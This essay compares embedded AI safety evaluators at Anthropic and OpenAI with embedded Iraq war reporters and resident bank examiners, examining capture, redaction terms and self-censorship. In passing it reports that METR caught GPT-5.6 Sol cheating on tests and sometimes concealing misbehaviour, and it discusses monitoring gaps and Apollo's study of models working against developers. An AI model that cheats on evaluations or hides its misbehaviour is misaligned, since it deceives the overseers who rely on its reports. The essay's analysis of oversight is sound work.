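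One result in the 2004 study does not fit the theory well. The researchers expected mass embedding to make coverage of Iraq as a whole more favourable than coverage of the earlier wars, but it did not. Coverage of Iraq averaged 3.70, compared with 3.90 for the Gulf War, when the military kept most reporters away from the fighting. Reporters outside the programme may have been more critical in 2003 and offset the embedded ones. Newspapers may also write about a successful advance in much the same way wherever their reporters are.

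### Television gives a different answer

Sean Aday and Steven Livingston of George Washington University and their students recorded 5,000 hours of television coverage between 17 March and 26 April 2003, including five American networks and the Arab network Al-Jazeera. By January 2004 they had analysed 150 hours. The GW Hatchet's *SMPA profs analyze war coverage* (2004) reports that they had expected embedding to make a large difference, but found fewer differences between embedded and other reporters than anticipated. Unilateral reporters were more likely to report civilian casualties, which fits what Lindner found in print.

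*Embedding the Truth* (2005), by Aday, Livingston and Maeve Hebert, found that embedded reporters had "among the highest percentage of neutral" stories of any type of reporter, as quoted in Walton's *Degrees of Access* (2008). According to The GW Hatchet, most American channels were neutral in tone, but about 40% of Fox News stories were supportive. A reporter's employer may therefore influence tone more than the troops they live with.

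An Indiana University study of CNN also found little support for the charge of bias. Embedded reporters used personal pronouns more often, but the researchers judged their reports free of personal values. PR Watch's *Embedded Reporters' Pronouns Aren't the Problem* objects that this is a narrow test of objectivity. A reporter can avoid "we" and still leave out what Iraqis thought.

Haigh and colleagues report that their group's companion study of television news also found embedded reports more favourable, as in print, so the difference between newspapers and television does not fully explain the disagreement. A likelier explanation is that the two groups of researchers counted different things as favourable. A reporter might describe, in flat language, a medic running under fire to reach a wounded marine. A researcher looking for open approval would call the story neutral, while one asking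 whether it makes the military look valuable or worthless would give it a high score.

### Affection, selection and events

We can't tell from these studies whether affection changed anyone's judgment. The embedded reporter who wrote about the medic may have chosen the story out of fondness for the unit, or because it happened in front of them that day.

Editors may also have sent reporters who got on well with soldiers or already knew military life, which makes it harder to tell whether embedding itself softened their coverage. The Pew Research Center gives the example of Oliver North, who praised a "remarkable display of military prowess" by "my marines" on Fox News. North had been a Marine officer for two decades, so a few days with a unit in Iraq are very unlikely to have created his attachment.

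If closeness softens judgment, embedded coverage should get warmer the longer a reporter stays. Neither newspaper study followed individual reporters, so neither could test this. Haigh and colleagues found that coverage became slightly more positive as the days passed, but this was a trend across all the articles, and time explained only about 1% of the variation. The gap between embedded and non-embedded reporters did not change significantly from the invasion to the occupation.

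Closeness also didn't stop some reporters from filing bad news. Besides Branigin's account of the shooting of Iraqi civilians, the American Journalism Review mentions embedded reporters who wrote that marines were down to one ready-made meal a day and that the advance had stalled. The Pentagon spokeswoman who had designed the embedding programme promptly dismissed those reports. But a reporter who had taken the soldiers' side might well have written the same thing, because hungry marines had good reason to want it known and loyalty to a platoon can make a reporter more critical of the generals.

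The studies give reasonable evidence that embedded newspaper coverage was somewhat more favorable to the military, but much weaker evidence that friendship was the reason.

### Why asking people does not settle it

Embedded reporters mostly thought they had done well. Shahira Fahmy and Thomas Johnson surveyed 159 Iraq war reporters in early 2004 for *How We Performed* (2005), and Walton gives the main results. About 80% said that embedded journalists had covered the war successfully. Only 17.5% called embedded coverage biased and 21.4% called it sensationalised, but 90% agreed that it showed just a narrow slice of the conflict. Johnson and Fahmy's related paper, *Embeds' perceptions of censorship*, found that embedded journalists reported little censorship and said they had not censored themselves.

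These reporters readily admitted the limits of their position, so they were not simply defending their work. But people can notice that they saw only one valley more easily than that they have grown lenient, because they remember being unable to leave the unit, while no particular event marks the moment their judgment softens.

Research on company auditors explains how this can happen without dishonesty. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) sets out "moral seduction theory", an account of why professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. For example, an auditor might have to decide whether a client's largest customer will pay an overdue bill. The evidence is mixed, and a pessimistic answer would hurt the client's results. The auditor looks closely at the reasons for pessimism, finds some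 weaknesses, and accepts the reasons for optimism after a quick look. Each step feels like ordinary professional care. The next year, a pessimistic answer will also mean admitting that the previous year's answer was wrong.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, compared what people said publicly with what they concluded privately. Affiliation with an interested party swayed both, even when people had clear incentives to be objective. Because the private judgments matched the public ones, the researchers inferred that participants believed their own biased assessments.

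This suggests that rewarding evaluators for accuracy may not be enough to prevent capture. But the theory applies only partly to AI evaluators, because a company pays its auditor and can replace it, while METR and Transluce take no fee for their embedded work. The experiments on affiliation are more relevant to them than the history of accounting firms. An evaluator also has more chances than a reporter to favor the company slightly without noticing, because so many technical verdicts are close calls.

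### Examiners inside the banks

Bank examiners are the closest precedent for evaluators who stay for months. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York kept examiners in the offices of the large banks it supervised. David Beim of Columbia Business School later told the Senate that the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, had invited him to carry out a study in late spring 2009, after the financial crisis (Beim, 2014). Beim's 27-page report was confidential at first.

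Some of what Beim found sounds like capture through closeness. Several people believed that supervisors showed "excessive deference to banks" and so pursued problems less forcefully, according to a ProPublica investigation republished by Common Dreams (2014). One supervisor told the study team they had seen capture set in "within three weeks on the job", according to a footnote found by CU Times (2014). METR's first pilot at Anthropic also lasted three weeks. But the supervisor's remark was one person's impression, and it may describe long-serving colleagues more than a change in the speaker's own attitude.

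Other parts of the report point to the Fed's own management. Layers of vetting and a habit of deciding by consensus weakened examiners' findings. Examiners were afraid to speak up in case they made a mistake or contradicted a superior. Some of the people Beim's team interviewed blamed the deference on staff who lacked seniority, training and confidence. These problems could have made the findings just as timid even if examiners had never met bankers socially.

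The case is still useful because these examiners had a legal right of access yet depended on bankers to explain things to them. According to the report, as quoted by Bloomberg News, examiners relied on good relationships with bankers and often believed "that a non-confrontational style will enhance that process". Politeness may have got them more information, but someone who is polite for a year to get information may find it hard to write a critical report at the end.

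Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings, and in 2014 ProPublica and NPR argued that the recordings supported Beim's findings. In a lawsuit, Segarra said that the Fed had not followed the recommendations in Beim's report and had fired her for following them, according to CU Times. The New York Fed rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said that it had dismissed her solely for her performance. A federal court dismissed her suit on legal grounds, without resolving the argument about deference.

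Later that year, Beim and the New York Fed both gave evidence at a Senate hearing on capture, *Improving Financial Institution Supervision*. The recordings are limited evidence because they come from one employee in a dispute with her employer and cover one team at one bank. Beim's report is stronger evidence because the Fed commissioned it and did not want to look weak. Neither source compares resident examiners with examiners who visited from outside, so neither shows how much of the deference came from working inside the bank.

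### What AI evaluators have done so far

The best evidence against capture in AI evaluation is a review that METR published in May 2026. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion.

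METR said the survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. Its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response to one question as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially, and dangerously, before it could automate the work completely. METR recommended a larger survey with different wording, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning.

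METR published two versions of this review. The original covers the risk report as Anthropic first sent it, and the updated version covers the changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. METR advises people to read the original. Publishing the original matters because a company that fixes a weak argument after criticism could otherwise leave the public with a sound report, a mild review and no sign that anything had been wrong. Both versions have an appendix that explains the review process and how the two versions differ.

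A captured evaluator would probably not have written that review, but the review is not a very hard test of capture. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because its own evaluations, and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field, suggested that the model was not capable enough. METR therefore never had to tell Anthropic that a model was dangerous. The review also relied mainly on documents, whereas METR's current team works inside the company.

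Later embedded work is also somewhat reassuring. METR's report on AI-accelerated research and Apollo's public complaint about OpenAI show that evaluators can be blunt early on, before friendships have had much time to form. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, and the second or third year of such an arrangement would properly test whether working alongside people softens evaluators' judgment.

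Evaluators and developers also had close ties before any evaluators worked inside AI companies. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, notes that there are many questions about the field's independence. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI, as had Paul Christiano. METR began at Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and he later joined the US government's testing institute. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming UK AISI's chief scientist. Balesni and Wang, the researchers OpenAI dismissed, had moved the other way, from evaluation to a developer.

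Some evaluators and AI companies also share funders. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested early in Anthropic and is the main donor to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has funded Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Friendships are less publicly documented than jobs and grants, so it is hard to say how many evaluators socialize with the people they assess.

None of this proves that anyone's judgment has softened. Somebody who has trained large models knows where to look for problems, and people who left a developer unhappily may judge it more harshly than a stranger would. But the shared background means that even an evaluator working remotely is not a true outsider. If embedded and remote evaluators both started out sympathetic to developers, comparing them could show no difference and still miss a bias they share.

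### A study that would test the claim

No study yet compares the judgments of embedded evaluators with those of outside ones, and until recently there was almost nothing to compare.

A useful study would randomly assign qualified people who are willing to do either job to work inside a developer or remotely. Friendlier people could then not select themselves for the inside places, which is the problem Oliver North illustrates. A third group should come from fields such as bank supervision or computer security and have no history with AI companies.

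An embedded evaluator normally sees more than a remote one, so a milder verdict might simply reflect better information. To remove that difference, researchers could give embedded and remote evaluators the same files describing flaws in monitoring systems, with company names and staff comments removed, and ask each person how serious each flaw was. Half of the files would come from the host company and half from a competitor. Participants would rate the flaws before starting, after three weeks and after six months.

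The pattern of answers would help separate capture from learning. If embedded evaluators became more lenient towards both companies, they might have learned how difficult monitoring is, and their leniency could be justified. If they became more lenient only towards cases they could recognise as their host's, affection or loyalty would be the likelier cause. Asking for some ratings in confidence and others for publication would show whether evaluators had changed their minds or were only softening what they wrote. Having raters score the published versions without knowing who wrote them would avoid the weakness in the newspaper studies.

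The main obstacle to an experiment is the small number of evaluators. Researchers would need about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of half a standard deviation, as in the study by Haigh and colleagues. For a gap of one standard deviation, they would need about 17. The METR and Apollo teams have six people each. Having each person judge many files would reduce the noise but could not make up for so few people. Developers would also have to agree to random assignment.

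Evaluation organisations could do a smaller part of this without any developer's permission. Before its staff start work inside a company, each organisation could have them rate a fixed set of invented cases, store the ratings securely, and have them rate the cases again every few months. Teams already inside have missed the chance to record their initial judgments, but Transluce's team may still have time because its pilot at OpenAI has only just begun.

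## Who decides what may be published

An evaluator has to publish its findings to inform the public, and its host usually wants to read them first. Hosts have secrets worth protecting, so most of the disagreement is about who reads the draft, what they may remove and why, and whether the public is told that something was removed. The US military set written rules on these questions before the invasion of Iraq, and they are a useful standard for judging the agreements AI developers have made since.

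### The Pentagon's rules of February 2003

The Pentagon's public affairs guidance of 10 February 2003 restricted which facts embedded reporters could publish, but not their opinions. It listed 14 kinds of information they could release and 19 they could not. Reporters could give approximate troop numbers and casualty figures, describe past missions in general terms, and name soldiers who consented. They could not report future operations, the rules of engagement, the exact strength of smaller units or, unless officials had released it, a unit's specific location. They also had to withhold a casualty's identity for 72 hours or until the military had told the family, whichever came first.

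The Pentagon added that it did not intend these rules to stop "derogatory, embarrassing, negative or uncomplimentary information". It told officers to decide within minutes where possible, and to ask "why not release" rather than "why release", so they needed a reason to withhold something.

AI evaluators, by contrast, have to justify publishing information. *Total research transparency would be nice* is an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who had just run a months-long process to inform the public about risks at AI companies. The writer complains that evaluators must justify in advance "why every scrap of information" they want to share bears closely on the risk.

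Commanders could delay a story with an embargo, but only to protect an operation, and they had to lift it once the danger had passed. They could also temporarily stop reporters from transmitting. A reporter who learned on Tuesday that a battalion would cross a river on Wednesday might have to wait until Thursday to report it, but could then publish the full account.

The military did not routinely review reporters' copy. It relied on "security at the source", which meant that soldiers kept secrets to themselves and commanders told reporters beforehand which details were sensitive. If a briefing was not enough to protect the material, as with detailed battle preparations, a commander could offer a reporter access to it in exchange for a security review. A reporter who refused lost only that access.

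The reviewer could look for sensitive or classified information but could not make editorial changes. If the reviewer found such information, the military would ask the reporter to remove it or hold the story. Reporters could appeal up the chain of command or to the Pentagon's press office. Officers were not to confiscate material. If a reporter refused to remove classified information, officers were to raise it with the news organisation's managers. The military's main sanction was to end the reporter's embed.

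The embedded journalists whom Johnson and Fahmy surveyed reported little censorship, which suggests that practice was reasonably close to the written rules, though some commanders may not have followed them.

### Military review of footage from Gaza

The Israeli military has imposed much tighter terms on foreign reporters. After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, Israel barred them from entering the territory on their own. The military took selected reporters in on short escorted visits, on condition that it could review their footage before broadcast. Reporters had to accept this review to go in with the military at all, whereas under the Pentagon's rules they accepted review in return for unusually sensitive access.

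Broadcasters generally disclosed these conditions. In November 2023, CNN told its audience that its team had been under military escort at all times and had to submit footage filmed in Gaza for review. It said that it had not submitted its final report and had retained editorial control. After a visit in November 2025, the BBC said that military personnel had seen its material before publication because of Israel's censorship laws, that it had kept editorial control, and that the visit had offered no access to Palestinians.

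Viewers could tell from these statements that a military reviewer had seen the pictures and that the broadcaster had written the words. They could not tell whether the reviewer had removed anything, or how important any missing footage was. Editorial control is also more limited when the host decides where the camera goes, because an editor can't show a street that the escort avoided.

Palestinian journalists reported from inside Gaza throughout the war, and foreign broadcasters depended heavily on their work. The war killed well over a hundred of these journalists. In 2024, the Foreign Press Association in Jerusalem petitioned Israel's Supreme Court to let foreign reporters enter Gaza independently. In January 2026, three months into a ceasefire, the government told the court that the ban on independent entry should remain for security reasons.

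### OpenAI's right to approve METR's reports

OpenAI's agreements with METR in 2025 gave the company more control over the text than the Pentagon had over an ordinary dispatch. In a "note on independence" in its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the redactions in an online comment. They covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report METR sent to OpenAI. Sato said none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone.

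METR put a similar note on its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. METR relied on several assurances from OpenAI that it had not independently verified, for example that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It summarised most of these assurances. But on the assumptions behind its forecast of how capable OpenAI's models might become within six months, METR could say only that OpenAI had "shared confidential information", so readers can't judge whether that information supports the forecast.

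The terms were much the same in June 2026, when METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a footnote in the report, OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material and intellectual property, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone.

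OpenAI does not seem to have used its power to suppress bad news. METR reported that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup, and that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour. Even so, METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". A company can easily keep to an informal understanding while the findings are tolerable, and neither side had yet tested this one with a finding that threatened a major release.

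### How the terms changed in 2026

METR won the right to publish its Frontier Risk Report without the approval of the four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It first wrote a private report for each company. After each company decided which of its non-public information could appear, METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy.

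The companies still had a good deal of control. METR let each company withdraw without public notice at any time before the company had approved the use of its information, so a company could read a worrying private report and then stay out of the public one. The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, which it called a subjective judgment. Several interesting supporting details were removed without notice to readers.

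METR has also checked a developer's own redactions. When Anthropic publishes a risk report with passages removed, METR can read the full version and say whether the cuts seem fair. In its October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report, METR found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. In March 2026, METR (2026) examined five redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labeled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR accepted that label, though it noted that one of the four contained commercially sensitive material rather than intellectual property. It thought publishing the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

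This kind of check gives readers a second opinion on whether the redactions are justified, without revealing what was redacted. It is harder to arrange when the redactions are in the evaluator's own report, because the evaluator would be assessing cuts to its own work and may have negotiated over them.

Under its autumn 2026 terms, Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analyses, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions of "certain sensitive findings", but for the assessment METR published in November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so this right could cover almost all the evidence in a report. METR's protection was its right to tell readers whether Anthropic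 had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

### OpenAI's terms with Apollo

Apollo Research will publish two reports on its pilot at OpenAI. One will cover whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and the other will cover evaluations, internal use and whether such behaviour would be detectable. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo says it will set out its methods, conclusions and limitations in each report, including any questions it could not assess.

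OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". This is close to the Pentagon's promise about embarrassing information and more explicit than anything METR had in its 2025 notes. But a record of a monitoring failure can be both confidential and unfavourable, so OpenAI could truthfully cite confidentiality when it mainly cares that the record is unfavourable. The Pentagon limited this problem by listing the facts it wanted to protect and providing an appeal. Apollo's statement mentions neither a list nor anyone who would settle a disagreement. Apollo may, however, explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

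Apollo also cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

OpenAI has some reason to want this rule. An engineer may be guessing about another team's work, and a formal attestation commits the company to a statement that could embarrass it if it proves false. But in 2003 the Pentagon put interviews with service members on the record. Branigin's report on the shooting of Iraqi civilians quoted a captain and his crew, and it contradicted the Pentagon's account of the warning shots. If Branigin had needed the Pentagon's attestation to use those quotes, he probably would not have got it.

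If an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues routinely ignore an alert, Apollo can check OpenAI's monitoring records and report the claim if they confirm it. If nobody logs whether staff read the alert, Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation to report it. The rule therefore does the most harm when a company keeps poor records, which is also when evaluators most need to rely on what staff say.

### The agreements compared

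| Agreement | Review before publication | Grounds for removal | Telling readers about removals | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, 2003 | Only in exchange for specially sensitive access | Listed operational details | Not restricted | No, but it could end the embed |
| Israeli military escorts in Gaza | All footage | Military security | Broadcasters disclosed the review but usually not its effects | Yes, over footage |
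| OpenAI and METR, 2025 to June 2026 | Whole report | Confidentiality, by informal understanding | METR disclosed the review | Yes, over conclusions that relied on non-public information |
| METR's four-company pilot, early 2026 | Each company approved the use of its own information | Any non-public information | Only if METR judged the removal highly relevant | No, but a company could withdraw silently |
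| Anthropic and METR, autumn 2026 | Yes, for redactions | Any non-public information | METR may say whether findings depended on it | No veto over risk analyses |
| OpenAI and Apollo, November 2026 | Yes, for redactions | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo may explain the effect on its conclusions | Only over unconfirmed information from staff |

Over about 15 months, the developers gave up most of their formal power to block an evaluator's conclusions, but they kept wide control over the evidence. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much that control can matter.

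### METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI. Brinsa writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither asked for nor received access to run unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

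Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the speed-up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized this as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before, omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks, for which the evidence is strongest.

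The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests into one number. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions, including some about how question difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

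METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included other developers' models in the analysis. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models are.

A reader with only these numbers could reasonably believe either that progress had barely accelerated or that it had nearly tripled. METR settled on an estimate of about two, partly because of evidence it could not publish. In its redaction statement, METR wrote that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its highest-level conclusions about risk. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that evaluators would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public.

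The redactions matter most for judging whether progress will keep accelerating. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so a reader who suspects that a shortage of computing power will soon slow the company down can't see how METR dealt with that possibility.

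Anthropic said it had cut confidential details that competitors could use to speed up their own work. This is credible because the company had shown METR measurements from several stages of training and forecasts for a future model, and a competitor could have learned from these which methods were working. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the same grounds. A company that cared only about its commercial lead would have made much the same cuts, so readers can't tell from the stated reason how much weight safety carried. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

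METR gave readers a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table and the text together describe every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions, though some were hard to describe clearly without revealing what had been redacted. With the table, readers can see which parts of the argument rest on published evidence and ask Anthropic for a particular missing item. If the evidence comes out later, they can check whether METR described it fairly. They can't tell from the table how strong the missing evidence is, or whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

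Anthropic did allow some awkward findings to be published. Its public risk report in August had described the speed-up from AI as significant but below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Nobody outside the company could have noticed this difference without reading both versions.

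METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) the same day, under the same redaction terms. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. These examples are good evidence that Anthropic did not remove findings merely because they were unwelcome, though they don't rule out that some of the hidden evidence was more unwelcome.

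### Conclusions without the evidence

Even when an evaluator publishes its evidence, readers have to trust that it did not make the evidence up. If it publishes only a conclusion, they also have to trust that it looked in the right places and interpreted what it found correctly. Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that trusting evaluators not to fabricate evidence is mostly unavoidable. She argues that readers should not have to trust evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions and should be able to form their own views from the reports.

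The second kind of trust is more to ask of readers when the hidden evidence is ambiguous. Almost anyone who read a log would agree on whether it contained a certain message, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. The METR staff who saw the evidence did not all reach the same view. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment where competent people disagree, and METR said that they had to do so "much more than would be ideal".

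In an earlier review from May 2026, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 but not the argument for it. METR added that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Readers who saw the conclusion without METR's reasoning would have thought that METR had endorsed Anthropic's argument.

METR could find those faults partly because it had more to read than the public did. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private supplement containing an internal review of Anthropic's report, some results from its monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the list of survey questions. Without that supplement, METR would have had to judge Anthropic's report much as the public had to judge METR's work in November, without seeing the private material behind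 it.

Readers have some grounds for trusting METR's November conclusion. METR has repeatedly published criticism of the companies that give it access. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the researchers were probably not just finding what they had hoped to find. These are stronger reasons to think METR is honest and careful than to think it weighed ambiguous evidence correctly.

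Cotra gives three reasons for publishing as much evidence as possible. Companies could learn about one another's safety practices in enough detail to copy them. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid progress, could help set standards. Everyone could also judge the evaluators, so a company would benefit less from hiring a friendly one. She accepts that secrecy and limited time will always leave gaps. METR's own report on the Hugging Face break-in explained its methods but did not include the prompts or code it used.

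The first of these aims can conflict directly with Anthropic's reason for redacting, which was to stop competitors from learning from the report. The conflict is smaller for safety practices than for research speed, because a competitor that copies a better monitoring system makes its own models safer, while one that copies a more efficient training method gets to dangerous models sooner. Evaluators therefore have a stronger case for publishing evidence about safeguards than about how fast a company is advancing. METR's assessment dealt with research speed, the subject on which secrecy is easiest to defend.

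Others could still check evidence that is withheld from the public. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the assessment and was willing to accept the redactions as a condition of it, but he urged Congress to subpoena the company and read the full report. Withheld details could also be published later, as they were in 2003 when a military embargo ended once the operation was no longer at risk. METR's redaction statement gives no date for releasing what Anthropic removed, although some of the training figures will presumably become less valuable to competitors as methods change.

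## Whether fear of losing access leads to self-censorship

An evaluator may leave a criticism out of its draft because it wants to be invited back. The developer then has nothing to redact, and readers never learn of the criticism. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from journalism, where officials have long been able to withdraw a reporter's credentials.

### How a sanction works without being used

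A host can influence what people publish without punishing anyone, if those people value their access highly and are unsure what would make them lose it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evaluator cares only about informing the public and thinks its access to a developer over the next two years will produce 100 points of public benefit. It finds a minor fault, such as gaps in an incident log, and thinks publishing it would be worth 2 points. It guesses there is a 5% chance the developer would take offence and end the arrangement. The expected loss from publishing is 5% of 100, or 5 points, which exceeds the 2-point benefit, so the evaluator leaves the fault out.

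The same evaluator then finds that the developer's monitoring misses one harmful action in five. It thinks publishing this finding is worth 60 points and has a 30% chance of ending its access. The expected loss is 30 points, so it publishes. A dependent evaluator can therefore report large problems while withholding small ones. If it withholds ten small criticisms, the public loses 20 points of benefit and the chance to see any pattern the ten would have shown together.

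The evaluator leaves out the minor criticism whenever it thinks the chance of losing access is above 2%. Clear terms that it trusted might bring its estimate below that. If the terms are vague, it can hardly rule out a 5% chance, even if the developer has never expelled anybody and never would. An evaluator with plenty of other work might lose only 20 points if it lost access. At a 5% chance, its expected loss would be 1 point, so it would publish the minor criticism too.

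Staying silent can also hurt the evaluator. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone later discovers the omission, and that the damage to the evaluator's credibility would be 70 points. The expected loss from silence is then 3.5 points of damage plus the 2 points of lost benefit, or 5.5 in all, and the dependent evaluator does better to publish. So an evaluator's candour depends partly on how likely its omissions are to be discovered.

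### Punishment in 1945 and profiling in 2009

On 7 May 1945, Edward Kennedy, who ran the Associated Press's Paris bureau, and 16 other correspondents watched German commanders surrender at Reims. The correspondents had promised to hold the news until Allied headquarters released it. Officials then extended the delay to 36 hours so that the Soviet Union could stage a second ceremony in Berlin. When German radio announced the surrender, Kennedy concluded that the delay was political and no longer protected soldiers. He dictated the story to London over a telephone line that the censors did not monitor.

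The Allied command withdrew Kennedy's accreditation and briefly stopped AP from sending any news from Europe. More than 50 correspondents signed a protest against him. AP publicly disowned what he had done and later dismissed him. In 2012, nearly half a century after he died, AP's chief executive apologised and said the agency had handled the matter "in the worst possible way".

Officials punished Kennedy for breaking a specific promise, not for criticism. AP's reaction is more relevant to evaluators. The military had penalised the whole agency, which gave AP a reason to enforce the military's rule on its own staff. Evaluation organisations face a similar incentive, since one researcher's careless remark could end access for all their colleagues.

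In August 2009, the newspaper *Stars and Stripes* reported that the US military in Afghanistan was paying a public relations company, the Rendon Group, to profile reporters who wanted to embed. The company graded the reporters' earlier stories as positive, neutral or negative and suggested how to get better coverage from those reporters. The military said it used the profiles to prepare for interviews, not to select reporters. An Army official then acknowledged that officers had used such profiles to turn reporters away as recently as 2008. The military ended the contract within days.

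The profiling did not strictly break the Pentagon's 2003 promise about embarrassing coverage, because it affected which reporters were admitted, not what they could file once embedded. But a reporter who knew about it would have had good reason to worry about their next application. Evaluators could have the same worry about a developer that allows harsh findings in every contract but can choose which evaluators to hire next.

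### The Associated Press and the White House

In January 2025, President Trump ordered the government to call the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America. The Associated Press (AP) said it would keep using the old name and mention the new one. On 11 February, White House officials told AP that its reporters would lose access to the Oval Office, the president's aircraft and other spaces with limited room for reporters unless it changed its usage. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press describes what followed in its case summary, *The Associated Press v. Budowich* (2025).

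AP sued ten days later. On 8 April, Judge Trevor McFadden ordered the White House to stop excluding it, holding that a government that admits some journalists cannot shut out others "because of their viewpoints". The case was unusually easy to prove because, as the D.C. Circuit (2025) noted in summarising McFadden's findings, officials had "candidly stated" that they excluded AP over its choice of name.

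The appeals court nonetheless paused most of that order on 6 June by two votes to one, and the full court left the pause in place in July. The majority reasoned that the president may choose whom to admit to small private spaces such as the Oval Office. Judge Cornelia Pillard dissented, warning that the same reasoning could be applied to the entire press corps, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Appeals court hands AP incremental loss in its effort to regain access*. After the June ruling, AP could still question the president sometimes, but less often than before (Erie News Now, *White House ban on Associated Press can continue, appeals court rules*).

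AP knew what the White House wanted and refused, accepting the loss of access rather than censoring itself. It could do so partly because it is a large organisation with many other ways to cover a president. Self-censorship is more likely among smaller outlets that watched. If AP could lose its seat over a place name, an editor elsewhere might reasonably see more risk in a mildly hostile headline. AP argued in its lawsuit that the exclusion would chill the speech of others in its position. Nobody can say how many editors reacted that way, because an outlet that switched to "Gulf of America" might have done so out of fear, agreement or a wish to match official maps.

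The White House went further in September 2026, when it barred CNN, MS NOW and Politico from the building. The courts reacted faster this time, and within about a week a federal judge ordered the White House to readmit them because the abrupt ban had probably violated their right to fair procedure (Law360, *White House Must Restore Press Passes To CNN, Others*). In October, a judge ruled that the president could not ban news organisations for coverage he disliked, at least until a trial (Folkenflik, 2026, *CNN, MS NOW and Politico prevail against White House*).

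### The Pentagon's credential rules

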